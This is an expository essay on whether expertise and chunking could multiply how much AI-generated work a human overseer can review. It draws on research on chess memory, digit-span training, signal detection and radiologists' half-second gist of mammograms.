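# Expertise, chunking and training as ways to increase how much AI work a human can oversee

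## What limits a human overseer, and what a multiplier would be

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Overseers have limited attention, though, and AI systems produce more work to check every year. Research on this mismatch, called scalable oversight, mostly looks for ways to get the most out of a fixed amount of human checking. Another possibility is to increase how much each person can check. Chess players, radiologists and pilots learn to take in far more of their material than beginners can, and people who oversee AI might learn to do the same.

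An engineer who maintains a piece of software and receives a large AI-written change can accept it into the program or reject it. BestHub's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml faced this choice with a change of more than 13,000 lines. The person who submitted it had let the AI choose even the copyright attribution and had not questioned the result. Gabriel Scherer, one of the maintainers, rejected the change because he had legal concerns, nobody had discussed the design beforehand, and the project had few reviewers for so much code.

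According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. The engineer has enough control, since she can always reject the AI's work, but she has difficulty knowing when to do so.

### How fast a person takes in information

Human oversight may be limited by how slowly people process information. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from most of a century and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather around a billion. The smaller number counts only information that matters to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes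 each second.

An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at 10 bits per second. To estimate the rate for perception without much movement, Zheng and Meister use blindfolded Rubik's cube solving. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a recent record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, which gives 11.8 bits per second.

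Practice does not seem to raise the rate much. The world record for memorising binary digits is about 5 bits per second, the record for a shuffled pack of cards is about 18, and professional play of the video game StarCraft is about 10. Volunteers in laboratory experiments who press a key to match a light manage about 5. If training could multiply the raw rate many times over, one would expect to see it in champions. This is only an inference, because Zheng and Meister mostly list practised performers without comparing them to beginners on the same task, and they trust many of their estimates only to within a factor of two. Their highest figures, 30 to 50 bits per second for recognising objects, 28 to 45 for reading English and 39 for speech, are for skills that most adults have practised since childhood.

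According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that this limit holds for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of a person's information. Their objection matters for theories of the brain but has little bearing on code review, which is highly deliberate. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

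The rate explains only part of the engineer's trouble. At 40 characters a line, 13,000 lines come to 520,000 characters, which would take her between three and a little over five hours to read once at the speeds in Zheng and Meister's survey. She cannot save much time by skimming, because speed readers who triple their rate lose comprehension. Five hours of reading is feasible, but at the end she may still not know whether to accept the change. Her verdict, accept or reject, carries at most one bit, and the speed of her eyes or fingers does not explain why it is so hard to reach.

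### Comprehension and working memory

The second limit is comprehension, which means understanding why a piece of work is the way it is well enough to predict how it behaves and where it fails. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes code review as fundamentally a comprehension activity, and cites earlier research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main challenge. Suppose one line deletes a temporary file. Any programmer can read that line in a second, but whether it is safe depends on whether another part of the program, perhaps 4,000 lines away, is still using the file. To judge that, the engineer has to keep both places in mind at once, along with whatever connects them.

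Working memory, the few items a person can hold in mind and use at once, fills up quickly. The load is heavier when the AI is an agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the overseer must keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions while judging each new decision, and that current interfaces do little to help.

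The classic account of the limit is *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), in which the psychologist George Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited in how many items it can hold, but that each item can contain a lot of information. He called these items chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern, stored in long-term memory, that counts as one item. Miller had first supposed that memory holds a constant number of bits. A person can repeat back about seven decimal digits, which is 23 bits, so the same person should manage only two or three words drawn from a list of a thousand, at about 10 bits each. The experiment gave about five words. With binary digits, at one bit each, the span was about nine. Memory therefore held about 50 bits of words but only 9 bits of binary digits, while the number of items changed much less.

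A learner of Morse code first hears each dot and dash separately, then hears letters, and later words. At each step, a single unit contains more of the message. Miller's colleague Sidney Smith tested this principle with binary digits. The 18-digit sequence 101000100111001110 is too long for anyone to repeat after one hearing. Replacing each group of three digits with a number from 0 to 7 turns it into 504716, which is easy to repeat. Smith practiced several such schemes. He could normally remember 12 digits from 0 to 7, which encode 36 binary digits when grouped by threes. Grouping by fours or fives let him remember about 40.

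He also gave the schemes to twenty volunteers, who studied them for five or ten minutes. All of them improved, but by less than calculated. Miller's explanation was that the translation has to be almost automatic, or people lose the next group while they are still naming the last one. People who know the rule still need practice before they can use it to form chunks this quickly.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treated Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argued that people hold about four chunks once an experiment stops them from grouping or rehearsing the items. Chen and Cowan, in experiments that appear in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, kept people from rehearsing silently and found that they recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair, so learning the pairs doubled the number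 of words they held. The limit also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of four or five for colours but only one or two for shaded cubes. For an overseer, the exact number matters less than that it is small in all of these estimates. Training increases how much each chunk contains rather than the number of chunks, and the best-known example is the recall of chess masters.

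All this fits with a fixed rate in bits, because the information in a page depends on who reads it. To a typist who knows English, the next character is mostly predictable and carries about one bit. To a typist for whom the 26 letters and the space are all equally likely, it carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. At 10 bits per second, the first typist gets through about ten characters a second and the second about two, so knowing English allows nearly five times as much text at the same bit rate. (These speeds are calculated, not measured, though Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down sharply when the characters are random.) Similarly, an engineer who has seen a hundred versions of a routine needs to attend only to the places where a new one differs. "More information per unit of attention" means covering more of the work for the same number of surprising bits.

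The gain depends on the code resembling what the reviewer already knows, and she can easily miss a fault in code that looks like a familiar pattern.

### Oversight capacity, d′ and the multiplier

Oversight capacity is how much AI work a person can review in a given time while catching a stated share of its faults. The multiplier is a trained overseer's oversight capacity divided by an untrained one's, at equal accuracy. Accuracy here must also count sound work wrongly rejected, because a reviewer can catch every fault by rejecting everything.

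Two proportions are therefore necessary. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound changes that she rejects as well. From these one computes her sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The formula assumes that each change leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, which varies in a bell curve around one average for sound changes and around a higher average for faulty ones. It also assumes that the two curves are equally wide. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′, and a d′ of 0 means that she is guessing. d′ does not measure where she sets her threshold for rejecting a change.

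Suppose that 100 changes arrive, of which 20 are faulty. The figures below are invented.

| Reviewer | Changes per hour | Faulty changes caught (of 20) | Sound changes rejected (of 80) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, careful | 2 | 16 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Untrained, hurried | 4 | 10 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Untrained, hurried and stricter | 4 | 16 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Trained | 6 | 16 | 8 | 2.1 |

The standard here is to catch 80% of faults while rejecting no more than 10% of sound work. The careful untrained reviewer meets it at two changes an hour and the trained one at six, so the multiplier is 3. The hurried reviewer works twice as fast but doesn't meet the standard, so her extra speed doesn't count. She can catch as many faults as before by rejecting changes more readily, as in the third row, but then she rejects a third of the sound work, because she still can't tell faulty work from sound work as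 well as she could when working carefully.

The hurried reviewer gets no credit for her speed because she also approves more faulty changes. In fifty hours the careful reviewer approves 4 faulty changes, while the hurried one reviews twice as many changes and approves 20 faulty ones. Colleagues will build on these approved changes without checking them again. Hurrying helps only if the team merges changes that nobody has read. In that case, out of 200 changes with 40 faults, the careful reviewer lets 24 through, including the 20 in the half she never opened, and the hurried one lets 20 through. But the team has given up the 80% standard in both cases.

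A multiplier also depends on the share of faults the reviewer is required to catch. The careful reviewer, with a d′ of 2.1, would have to reject 58% of the sound changes to catch 99% of faults. A gain measured when reviewers catch 80% of faults might be quite different at 99%.

### Volume and unfamiliar concepts

Early work on scalable oversight focused mainly on AI output that no human could understand. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output could overwhelm human oversight long before that point. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In public code projects from 224 organisations, Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Bodkin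 and colleagues call this decline only suggestive of reduced attention, and a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it. The data show that volume is rising, but not how soon AI work will exceed what experts can understand. If review hours per contributor stayed the same, reviewers would have needed a multiplier of about 2.8 to keep up with the growth over those two and a quarter years.

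A single project can also produce an enormous amount to review. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving the JavaScript toolkit Bun to the programming language Rust, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The original code was 535,496 lines long, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that the project would take a small team a full year. Reading that many lines once, at the speeds used above, would take a person 130 to 210 hours. The volume of AI work can double again, but the gain from training a person is hard to repeat, so one question is whether training can keep pace.

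The gain may also disappear when the concepts are unfamiliar. Chunks come from past experience, which is why the typist loses her advantage when the letters are random. An AI may organise its work around a machine-only concept, a regularity that it uses but people have no word, pattern or rule for. An expert has no chunk for such a concept, so she may have to go through the work piece by piece, as a beginner would. Her multiplier on that work could then fall towards 1, even if there is only a little of it.

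## Chunking: how knowledge enlarges what memory can hold

Much of what psychologists know about chunks comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game, removed it after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that a grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after seeing the board for 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player, who was still a strong amateur, barely managed 50%.

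De Groot also found few differences in how masters and weaker players choose a move. Masters considered about as many moves and looked about as far ahead, but they spent their time on better moves. Much of masters' strength therefore seems to come from what they see in the first few seconds, before they calculate anything.

### Chase and Simon's experiments

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the recall task with a master, a class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner, who saw each position for five seconds. Some positions came from the middle of real games, some came from endgames, and others were real positions with the pieces moved to random squares. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after one look. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, estimated the figures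 for random boards from a graph.

| Position | Pieces on the board | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game | 24–26 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame | 12–15 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random | 24–26 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master remembered four times as much of a real middle game as the beginner did, but no more of a board of randomly placed pieces, so he did not simply have a better memory. His lead was also smaller in endgames, where the few remaining pieces form fewer standard patterns.

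He did worse than de Groot's grandmaster, probably because some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he could not make sense of those. On nine quieter positions he placed 81% of the pieces correctly, compared with 49% for the class A player and 33% for the beginner. He recognised the actual game in four of the nine, but this hardly helped him, since he scored 83% on those and 79% on the rest.

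Chase and Simon used a copying task to work out how to tell where one chunk in the master's memory ended and the next began. The player copied a position that stayed in view on a second board, and a video camera recorded each glance back at it. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after the same glance nearly always followed one another within 2 seconds. When the player glanced back between two pieces, the gap averaged 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause of more than 2 seconds, in the recall task as well, as the boundary between two chunks.

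They then checked whether the pieces within each group were related in chess terms. Pieces that came in quick succession defended each other, stood on adjacent squares, or shared a colour or type far more often than they would by chance. Pieces separated by a long pause had these relations at close to the chance rate. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings with their surrounding pieces, or clusters of one colour, all of which he would have seen thousands of times.

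The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon had not expected the number of chunks to differ, because they assumed that all three players could hold the same number in working memory. One of their explanations was that the master had worked out where some pieces ought to be. De Groot had found that a player could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting out the average master position. Filling in pieces this way raises a recall score, but a reviewer who filled in details the same way could miss a fault.

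Some of the evidence for chunks has held up better than the rest. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly describe how the pieces move. They identified chunks without using pauses, counting pieces as a chunk if someone recalled them together on two separate attempts. Neighbouring pieces shared 2.7 of Chase and Simon's relations in the non-players' chunks and 2.8 in the players' chunks. Those relations are therefore weak evidence of chess knowledge, since anyone might group a row of pawns of the same colour. Only attack and defence relations were clearly more common among the players.

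Chunk size did depend on knowledge. The largest chunk averaged 4.6 pieces for players and 2.6 for non-players. Among players, its size had a correlation with rating of 0.60 on game positions but only 0.15 on random ones.

### The small advantage on random boards

Stronger chess players recall random boards slightly better than weaker players do. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments with random boards and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only three players. That is too few to establish that experts lose their whole advantage on random material, as psychology textbooks came to report. For every 400 points of chess rating, roughly the distance from a strong amateur to a master, players recall about one more piece of a random board and about five more pieces of a real position.

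Gobet and Simon argue that masters have this advantage because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by accident, and a player who knows more patterns will find more of them. When they trained a computer program on real games, its recall of random boards also rose slowly as it learned more chunks. Better guessing does not seem to explain the advantage, because in the experiments where they could count wrong placements, masters made no more than weaker players.

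The pattern extends beyond chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts recalled more random material than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies. The average correlation was 0.36 for programmers who had read the lines of a program in shuffled order. But a shuffled program still consists of ordinary lines, so this figure may overstate how much expertise helps when the lines themselves are unconventional.

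### Chunking theory and the 50,000 patterns

Chase and Simon's explanation of this became known as chunking theory. It treats a player's long-term memory as a large, indexed collection of patterns. Looking at part of the board sets off a series of checks, such as whether there is a king on g1 and then whether there is a pawn on g2. Each check takes about 10 milliseconds, and together they lead to a stored pattern. Working memory holds only a label for that pattern, which the player can later use to recover the pieces one by one. Recognising a pattern can also bring a suitable move to mind, which would explain why masters think of good moves so quickly.

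In this theory, storing a new chunk takes about 8 seconds, so a player who sees a board for five seconds has little time to learn new patterns and has to rely on those he already knows. A random board contains almost none of them, so he remembers only a handful of single pieces.

Nobody has counted a master's chunks directly, but the usual estimate is about 50,000. It comes from a program that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote in 1973, which learned patterns and then did the recall task better than class A players but worse than masters. They extrapolated from its results that a grandmaster would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, which is comparable to the vocabulary of an educated adult.

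### Templates

Chunking theory had trouble explaining how well chess players remember positions after doing a second task or seeing several boards. If a player holds a position only in working memory, a second task should erase it. Neil Charness had players wait 30 seconds between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and gave some of them other work during the wait. Gobet reports that recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position did little harm. In other experiments, strong players saw several boards in a row and could still recall about four or five of them reasonably well. With only a handful of pieces per chunk, that many boards would require far more chunks than working memory could hold.

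Gobet and Simon responded with template theory. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots. The core might be the dozen or so pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares in a particular opening, and the slots hold whatever varies from game to game. A master who recognises the opening recalls the core at once and can fill each slot in about a second, much faster than he could learn a new chunk. He needs only five templates to remember five boards. The theory also assumes that visual working memory holds only three chunks, whereas Chase and Simon had assumed about seven.

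Templates also help explain why expertise takes so long to develop. At 8 seconds each, 50,000 chunks would take only about 110 hours to store, yet Simon and Chase estimated that becoming an expert takes about ten years. Gobet and Simon (1996) write in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* that learning a single template may take hours, and that a master has several thousand of them. If this is right, trainees would learn a list of patterns quickly and spend most of their time learning how the patterns combine and vary.

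Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested the two theories against each other, which differ on how many chunks players hold and how large the chunks are. Four masters, four class B players (ordinary club players) and four novices did the recall task both with a real board and on a computer. Masters recalled 70% of the pieces in game positions, class B players 45% and novices 17%. In random positions, the figures were 22%, 17% and 14%. On the computer, all three groups recalled fewer than three chunks on average. The masters' largest chunk typically had about 15 pieces, compared with 9 for class B players and 6 for novices.

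With the real board, the masters seemed to use 4.5 chunks and the class B players 4.8, and the chunks seemed smaller, although both groups recalled the same share of the pieces as before. Gobet and Clarkson suggest that players had to stop in the middle of a chunk to pick up more pieces, because a hand can hold only a few. These interruptions may also have misled Chase and Simon.

These numbers depend on the method, however. Gobet and Clarkson left out single pieces, which lowers the number of chunks, and included wrongly placed pieces, which can make chunks look larger. A novice has presumably not learned any six-piece patterns, so some of these chunks must be pieces placed in quick succession, including guesses. Masters recall more mainly because their chunks are larger. This result matters most for training, and it is less sensitive to these choices of method.

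### Rival accounts

The psychologist Dennis Holding rejected chunks altogether. In his theory, masters play better because they search more and better, judge the resulting positions more accurately, and know more about chess in general. A master remembers a new position as a combination of familiar themes, or as a typical position with a few differences. Holding argued that if players store patterns without their colour or location, about 2,500 patterns would be enough.

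K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts can store new material directly in long-term memory, quickly enough to use it as if it were working memory. They called this long-term working memory. It relies on a retrieval structure, a fixed set of cues that the expert prepares in advance and attaches new items to. For a chess player, this would be a mental board with 64 squares. In one supporting experiment, a strong player memorised a 40-move game without seeing a board. He could name the piece on any square in about 2 seconds, and was right more than 95% of the time.

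These accounts predict different results for random boards. Holding's theory implies that masters should recall them no better than weaker players do, because a random board has no theme and resembles no typical position. If masters used a mental board with 64 squares, they should have a large advantage, because it would hold a piece on any square equally well. Masters' actual advantage is small, as chunking theory and template theory predict. In one experiment, masters placed only about 17 of 26 pieces even after studying a random board for a full minute.

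Gobet and Simon tested Holding's estimate by measuring how well 25 players recalled mirror-image positions. Mirroring a position keeps every relation of attack and defence but moves the pieces to other squares. If players stored only the relations, mirroring should not affect recall. Swapping the left and right sides of the board reduced masters' recall from 77% to 63%, and class A players' from 35% to 28%. Swapping only the two colours' sides made little difference, perhaps because White and Black often set up their pieces in the same way. Players therefore seem to store many patterns together with their squares, which requires far more than 2,500 patterns. However, Gobet and Simon tested an extreme version of Holding's view, and they accept that players may also have more abstract knowledge.

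Ericsson and Kintsch can explain why an unrelated task during a delay does little harm to recall, since they hold that the position is already in long-term memory. Gobet argues that their theory has more trouble explaining memory for several boards shown in a row, because it gives a player only one mental board to put them on. Players might instead link each position to other knowledge in long-term memory, but the theory does not specify how quickly they could do so. Gobet adds that the theory could explain the results for random boards if the retrieval structure held familiar patterns instead of single pieces, but it would then rely mainly on pattern recognition and come close to template theory. Gobet helped to create template theory, so he is not a neutral judge. He concedes that Holding's theory explains some results well, such as the finding that players remember a position better when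 they have to evaluate it than when they only count its pieces.

All four accounts attribute the master's memory to knowledge gained through long practice, but they differ on how specific this knowledge is. This matters for an overseer because abstract knowledge might still help her when an AI solves a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form, while knowledge of specific patterns would help only if the form is familiar too.

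### The gain in bits

A rough calculation shows how much chunks could save. There are 12 kinds of chess piece (six types in two colours) and 64 squares. To name one piece on one square is to pick one of 12 × 64 = 768 possibilities, which takes log₂ 768, or about 9.6 bits. To name one chunk out of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and that already includes the squares its pieces stand on. Four chunks therefore take 62 bits. If each has four pieces, they stand for 16 pieces that would take 153 bits to name one at a time. The chunks reduce the cost by a factor of about 2.5. (The factor falls to about 1.9 if the order in which one lists the pieces or chunks doesn't matter.)

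This calculation treats all 50,000 chunks as equally likely. In reality some are much more common than others, and an efficient code gives the common ones shorter names. If an expert expects a pattern x with probability q(x), the ideal name for it has a length of log₂(1/q(x)) bits. What she pays on average depends on how often each pattern actually turns up, which is a second probability, p(x). The average works out as

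average code length = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the material, the sum over all patterns x of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x)). It measures how unpredictable the material is to someone who knows exactly how often each pattern occurs. Training cannot reduce the average number of bits a person needs per pattern below H(p).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), is the sum of p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x)). It measures the extra bits the expert needs because she learned the wrong expectations. It is zero if her expectations match the material exactly, and it grows as p and q become more different, because she has given short names to rare patterns and long names to common ones.

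Training can reduce D(p‖q) but not H(p). Random boards have a high H(p), so no training would make them easy. A mirrored board is as orderly as the original, so its H(p) is the same. A player who had grown up with mirrored chess would find it as easy as other players find the original, so in this model the masters' loss comes entirely from D(p‖q). An AI's work could likewise be full of regularities that its overseer has never learned.

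Suppose that chess positions come in groups of four pieces, and that an expert knows 50,000 such groups. She sees positions from a different tradition of chess, which has its own 50,000 standard groups. When she doesn't recognise a group, she names its pieces one by one. She needs one extra bit per group to mark whether she is naming the group or its pieces. An untrained person always names the pieces one by one, which takes 38.3 bits per group. The numbers below are calculated from these assumptions.

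| Share of groups the expert knows | H(p), bits | D(p‖q), bits | Expert's total, bits | Gain over untrained person | Gain if memory counts items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.6 | 1.0 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Three quarters | 16.4 | 5.9 | 22.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Half | 16.6 | 11.4 | 28.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| None | 15.6 | 23.7 | 39.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The material is about equally orderly in every row, but the expert's gain disappears as her knowledge matches it less. The gain falls quickly at first, and she loses nearly half her advantage over an untrained person when she fails to recognise a quarter of the groups, because an unfamiliar group takes up much more of her memory than a familiar one.

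The formula is exact for codes but only a model of memory. As Miller found, memory seems to be limited by the number of items, not bits. The last column of the table therefore assumes that a chunk and a single piece each take up one place in memory. The gain then starts higher, at 4, and still falls to 1. Neither column gives a multiplier for oversight, because remembering a position is a different task from finding what is wrong with it.

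### SF and the training of digit span

Chess masters have practised for years, so it is hard to tell how much of their memory comes from training and how much they started with. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon avoided this problem by training one student, known as SF, in the laboratory. Their paper *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that his memory span rose from an ordinary 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

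*A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes how SF memorized random digits, which he heard at a rate of one per second and then repeated in order. SF, a good long-distance runner, began to turn groups of three or four digits into running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group could not be a running time, he might treat it as an age or a date, so 1946 became one year after the Second World War. He took four to six months to perfect this system.

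Running times alone could not have taken SF so far, because seven groups of four digits make only 28, and he had trouble keeping more than three or four groups in order. He solved this by planning the arrangement of groups in advance, such as several groups of four digits followed by several groups of three. Later he arranged these sets into larger sets. This was a retrieval structure of the kind Ericsson later proposed for chess players. Another trainee invented an elaborate system of dates and times but never planned her groups in advance. She got stuck at about 18 digits after around a hundred hours and eventually gave up.

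Other people can learn SF's method. Chase and Ericsson taught it to a second runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of where SF had been at that point. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people with average spans who learned, with training, to recall 80 to 90 digits by turning them into dates or the names of objects and placing these along an imagined route.

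The training did not transfer to other material. After three months of practice with digits, SF tried the same task with letters and could remember only about six consonants. Running times did not help him remember consonants. Chase and Ericsson don't report testing him on letters again once his digit span was much longer, but they give other reasons to think that his working memory had not grown. He never put more than five digits into one group and never kept more than four groups in one set.

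## Perceptual expertise: what radiologists see in half a second

The chess players and SF had to remember what they saw or heard. An overseer has to find what is wrong with a piece of work, which is closer to what a radiologist does. Radiologists look for signs of disease in images that mostly come from healthy people, and those who specialise in mammograms (X-rays of the breast) read thousands of them a year. Some say an image can look bad before they have found anything wrong in it. Psychologists call this gist, an overall impression that the viewer forms before searching any part of the image.

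In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too short for a deliberate search. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the radiologists still noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a d′ of about 1. Their d′ was 2.5 when they could look freely. For a reader whose miss and false-alarm rates are equal, a d′ of 1 means judging 69% of images correctly, and 2.5 means 89%.

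### A glance, then a search

Kundel and Nodine explained the result with a two-stage model of search, which *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes. The radiologist first takes in the whole image and compares it with what she knows about normal and abnormal images. She then moves her eyes to anything that departs from the normal pattern and examines it closely before she decides. Later versions of this idea are called holistic processing. This knowledge is much like a chess master's. Bilalić and colleagues describe it as a large store of chunks, such as the typical appearance of pneumonia and its variations.

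Sheridan and Reingold (2017), in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, derive three predictions from the holistic account. Experts should have an advantage only on images from their own field, they should use peripheral vision to take in large regions at once, and they should benefit from a quick first glimpse. There is evidence for the first two. Radiologists do no better than other people when they search everyday scenes, and in one study by Kundel's group, radiologists had looked at two thirds of the cancers within a second of seeing the mammogram.

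The third prediction is less secure. Damien Litchfield and Tim Donovan found that a brief preview of an image did not help radiologists search it. But the radiologists had to search through a small window that moved with their gaze, and Bilalić and colleagues suggest that this stopped them from building on their first impression.

Bilalić and colleagues showed chest X-rays to 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students for 200 or 500 milliseconds. Half of the images were upside down. The students did no better than guessing in any condition. The radiologists beat chance on both orientations but did clearly worse on the upside-down images. The longer exposure raised their d′ to about 1.5 on upright images and made no difference on upside-down ones. Turning an X-ray upside down removes no information, so the radiologists' poorer performance suggests that their knowledge partly depends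 on seeing images in their usual form, as with the chess masters' poorer recall of mirrored boards.

In a second experiment, a marker showed the participants where to look, and they only had to decide whether the tissue there was a nodule (a small round growth). The students now did much better than chance. The radiologists' lead in d′ shrank from about 1 to about 0.6, and turning the image over no longer mattered. Much of the radiologists' advantage therefore seems to come from seeing how the parts of an image fit together, which also tells them where to look. But nodules are simple and distinctive, so the result might differ for something less well defined, such as pneumonia.

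Park, Azer and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception*, tried to separate what people perceive at a glance from what they find by searching. They showed 13 experienced and 13 inexperienced people each mammogram twice, first for half a second and then for 2.5 seconds, and asked for a rating each time. They fitted a statistical model that distinguishes a graded overall impression from the all-or-nothing event of spotting a lesion. The experienced group's advantage on the first view was mostly in the overall impression. On the second view they improved mainly because they spotted more lesions, while their overall impression stayed about as good. This fits the two-stage account, although the result relies on a small sample and on the model's assumptions.

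### Half a second with a mammogram

Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and their colleagues have done much of the research on gist in mammograms. In earlier experiments, they found that radiologists could tell normal from abnormal mammograms after a quarter of a second, with a d′ of about 1, while people without medical training could not. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), Evans, Haygood and colleagues looked for the source of this ability. Radiologists saw each image for half a second, rated how abnormal it was, and marked on an outline of the breast where they thought the abnormality lay.

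The radiologists did not need to compare the two breasts, since their d′ was 1.16 when they saw only one. They did not seem to be judging breast density either, since their ratings had almost no correlation with it. Fine detail mattered more than coarse structure. When Evans and colleagues blurred the images to remove fine detail, d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26, but when they removed the coarse structure instead, the radiologists did about as well as with the full image.

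Most surprisingly, radiologists could detect signs of cancer in images without a lesion. When a woman had cancer in one breast, radiologists who saw only the other, healthy-looking breast still did better than chance at telling her image from those of healthy women, with a d′ of 0.59. They also did slightly better than chance on patches of tissue that left out the lesion and covered about an eighth of a breast, with a d′ between 0.33 and 0.40. If the eight parts of a breast gave independent evidence, combining them would multiply d′ by √8, or about 2.8, for a total of roughly 1. Radiologists achieve close to that with a whole breast, so many weak signals spread through the tissue could be enough to explain the gist. Nobody has yet identified exactly what the radiologists are responding to.

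A few more seconds of viewing do not give untrained people the same impression. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, gave 23 students a short introduction to the signs of breast cancer and had them rate mammograms, once after half a second and once with no time limit. Their d′ did not differ reliably from 0 in either case. But Raat and colleagues asked for a first impression and told the students not to search the image, and even with no time limit the students took only about 4.2 seconds per image. The experiment therefore does not show how well an untrained person would do after a long and careful search.

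The radiologists in this experiment had the same instructions and gained little from unlimited time, which improved one measure of their accuracy but not another. Radiologists do gain when they are free to search. In an earlier laboratory study of mammograms, their d′ was 1.9 with free viewing, roughly twice their sensitivity after a glance.

Untrained people can learn some of this skill fairly quickly. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, gave 15 people nine training sessions in which they rated mammograms and were told only whether each one was normal or abnormal. Afterwards, 12 of the 15 had a higher d′ for every type of abnormal image. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 people also rose above chance on half-second views of tissue under a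 microscope after brief training. These trainees did not need to be told what to look for, which nobody knows, but they did need a correct answer for every image.

### Signs of cancer before a lesion is visible

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, tested whether radiologists can detect the gist before the cancer appears. They collected mammograms from women whose screening had found nothing but who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. In hindsight, an expert could see signs of the cancer in some of these images but not in others. The researchers mixed them with images of current cancers, of the healthy breast in women with cancer in the other breast, and of women who stayed healthy. Twenty-three radiologists and breast physicians saw 40 images of each type for half a second each.

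Brennan and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column below gives d′, calculated as √2 × z(AUC), which holds if the ratings of normal and abnormal images follow bell curves of equal width.

| Image, compared with normal ones | Median AUC | Approximate d′ |
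|---|---|---|
| Current cancer | 0.81 | 1.3 |
| Healthy breast opposite a cancer | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Earlier image, signs visible in hindsight | 0.64 | 0.5 |
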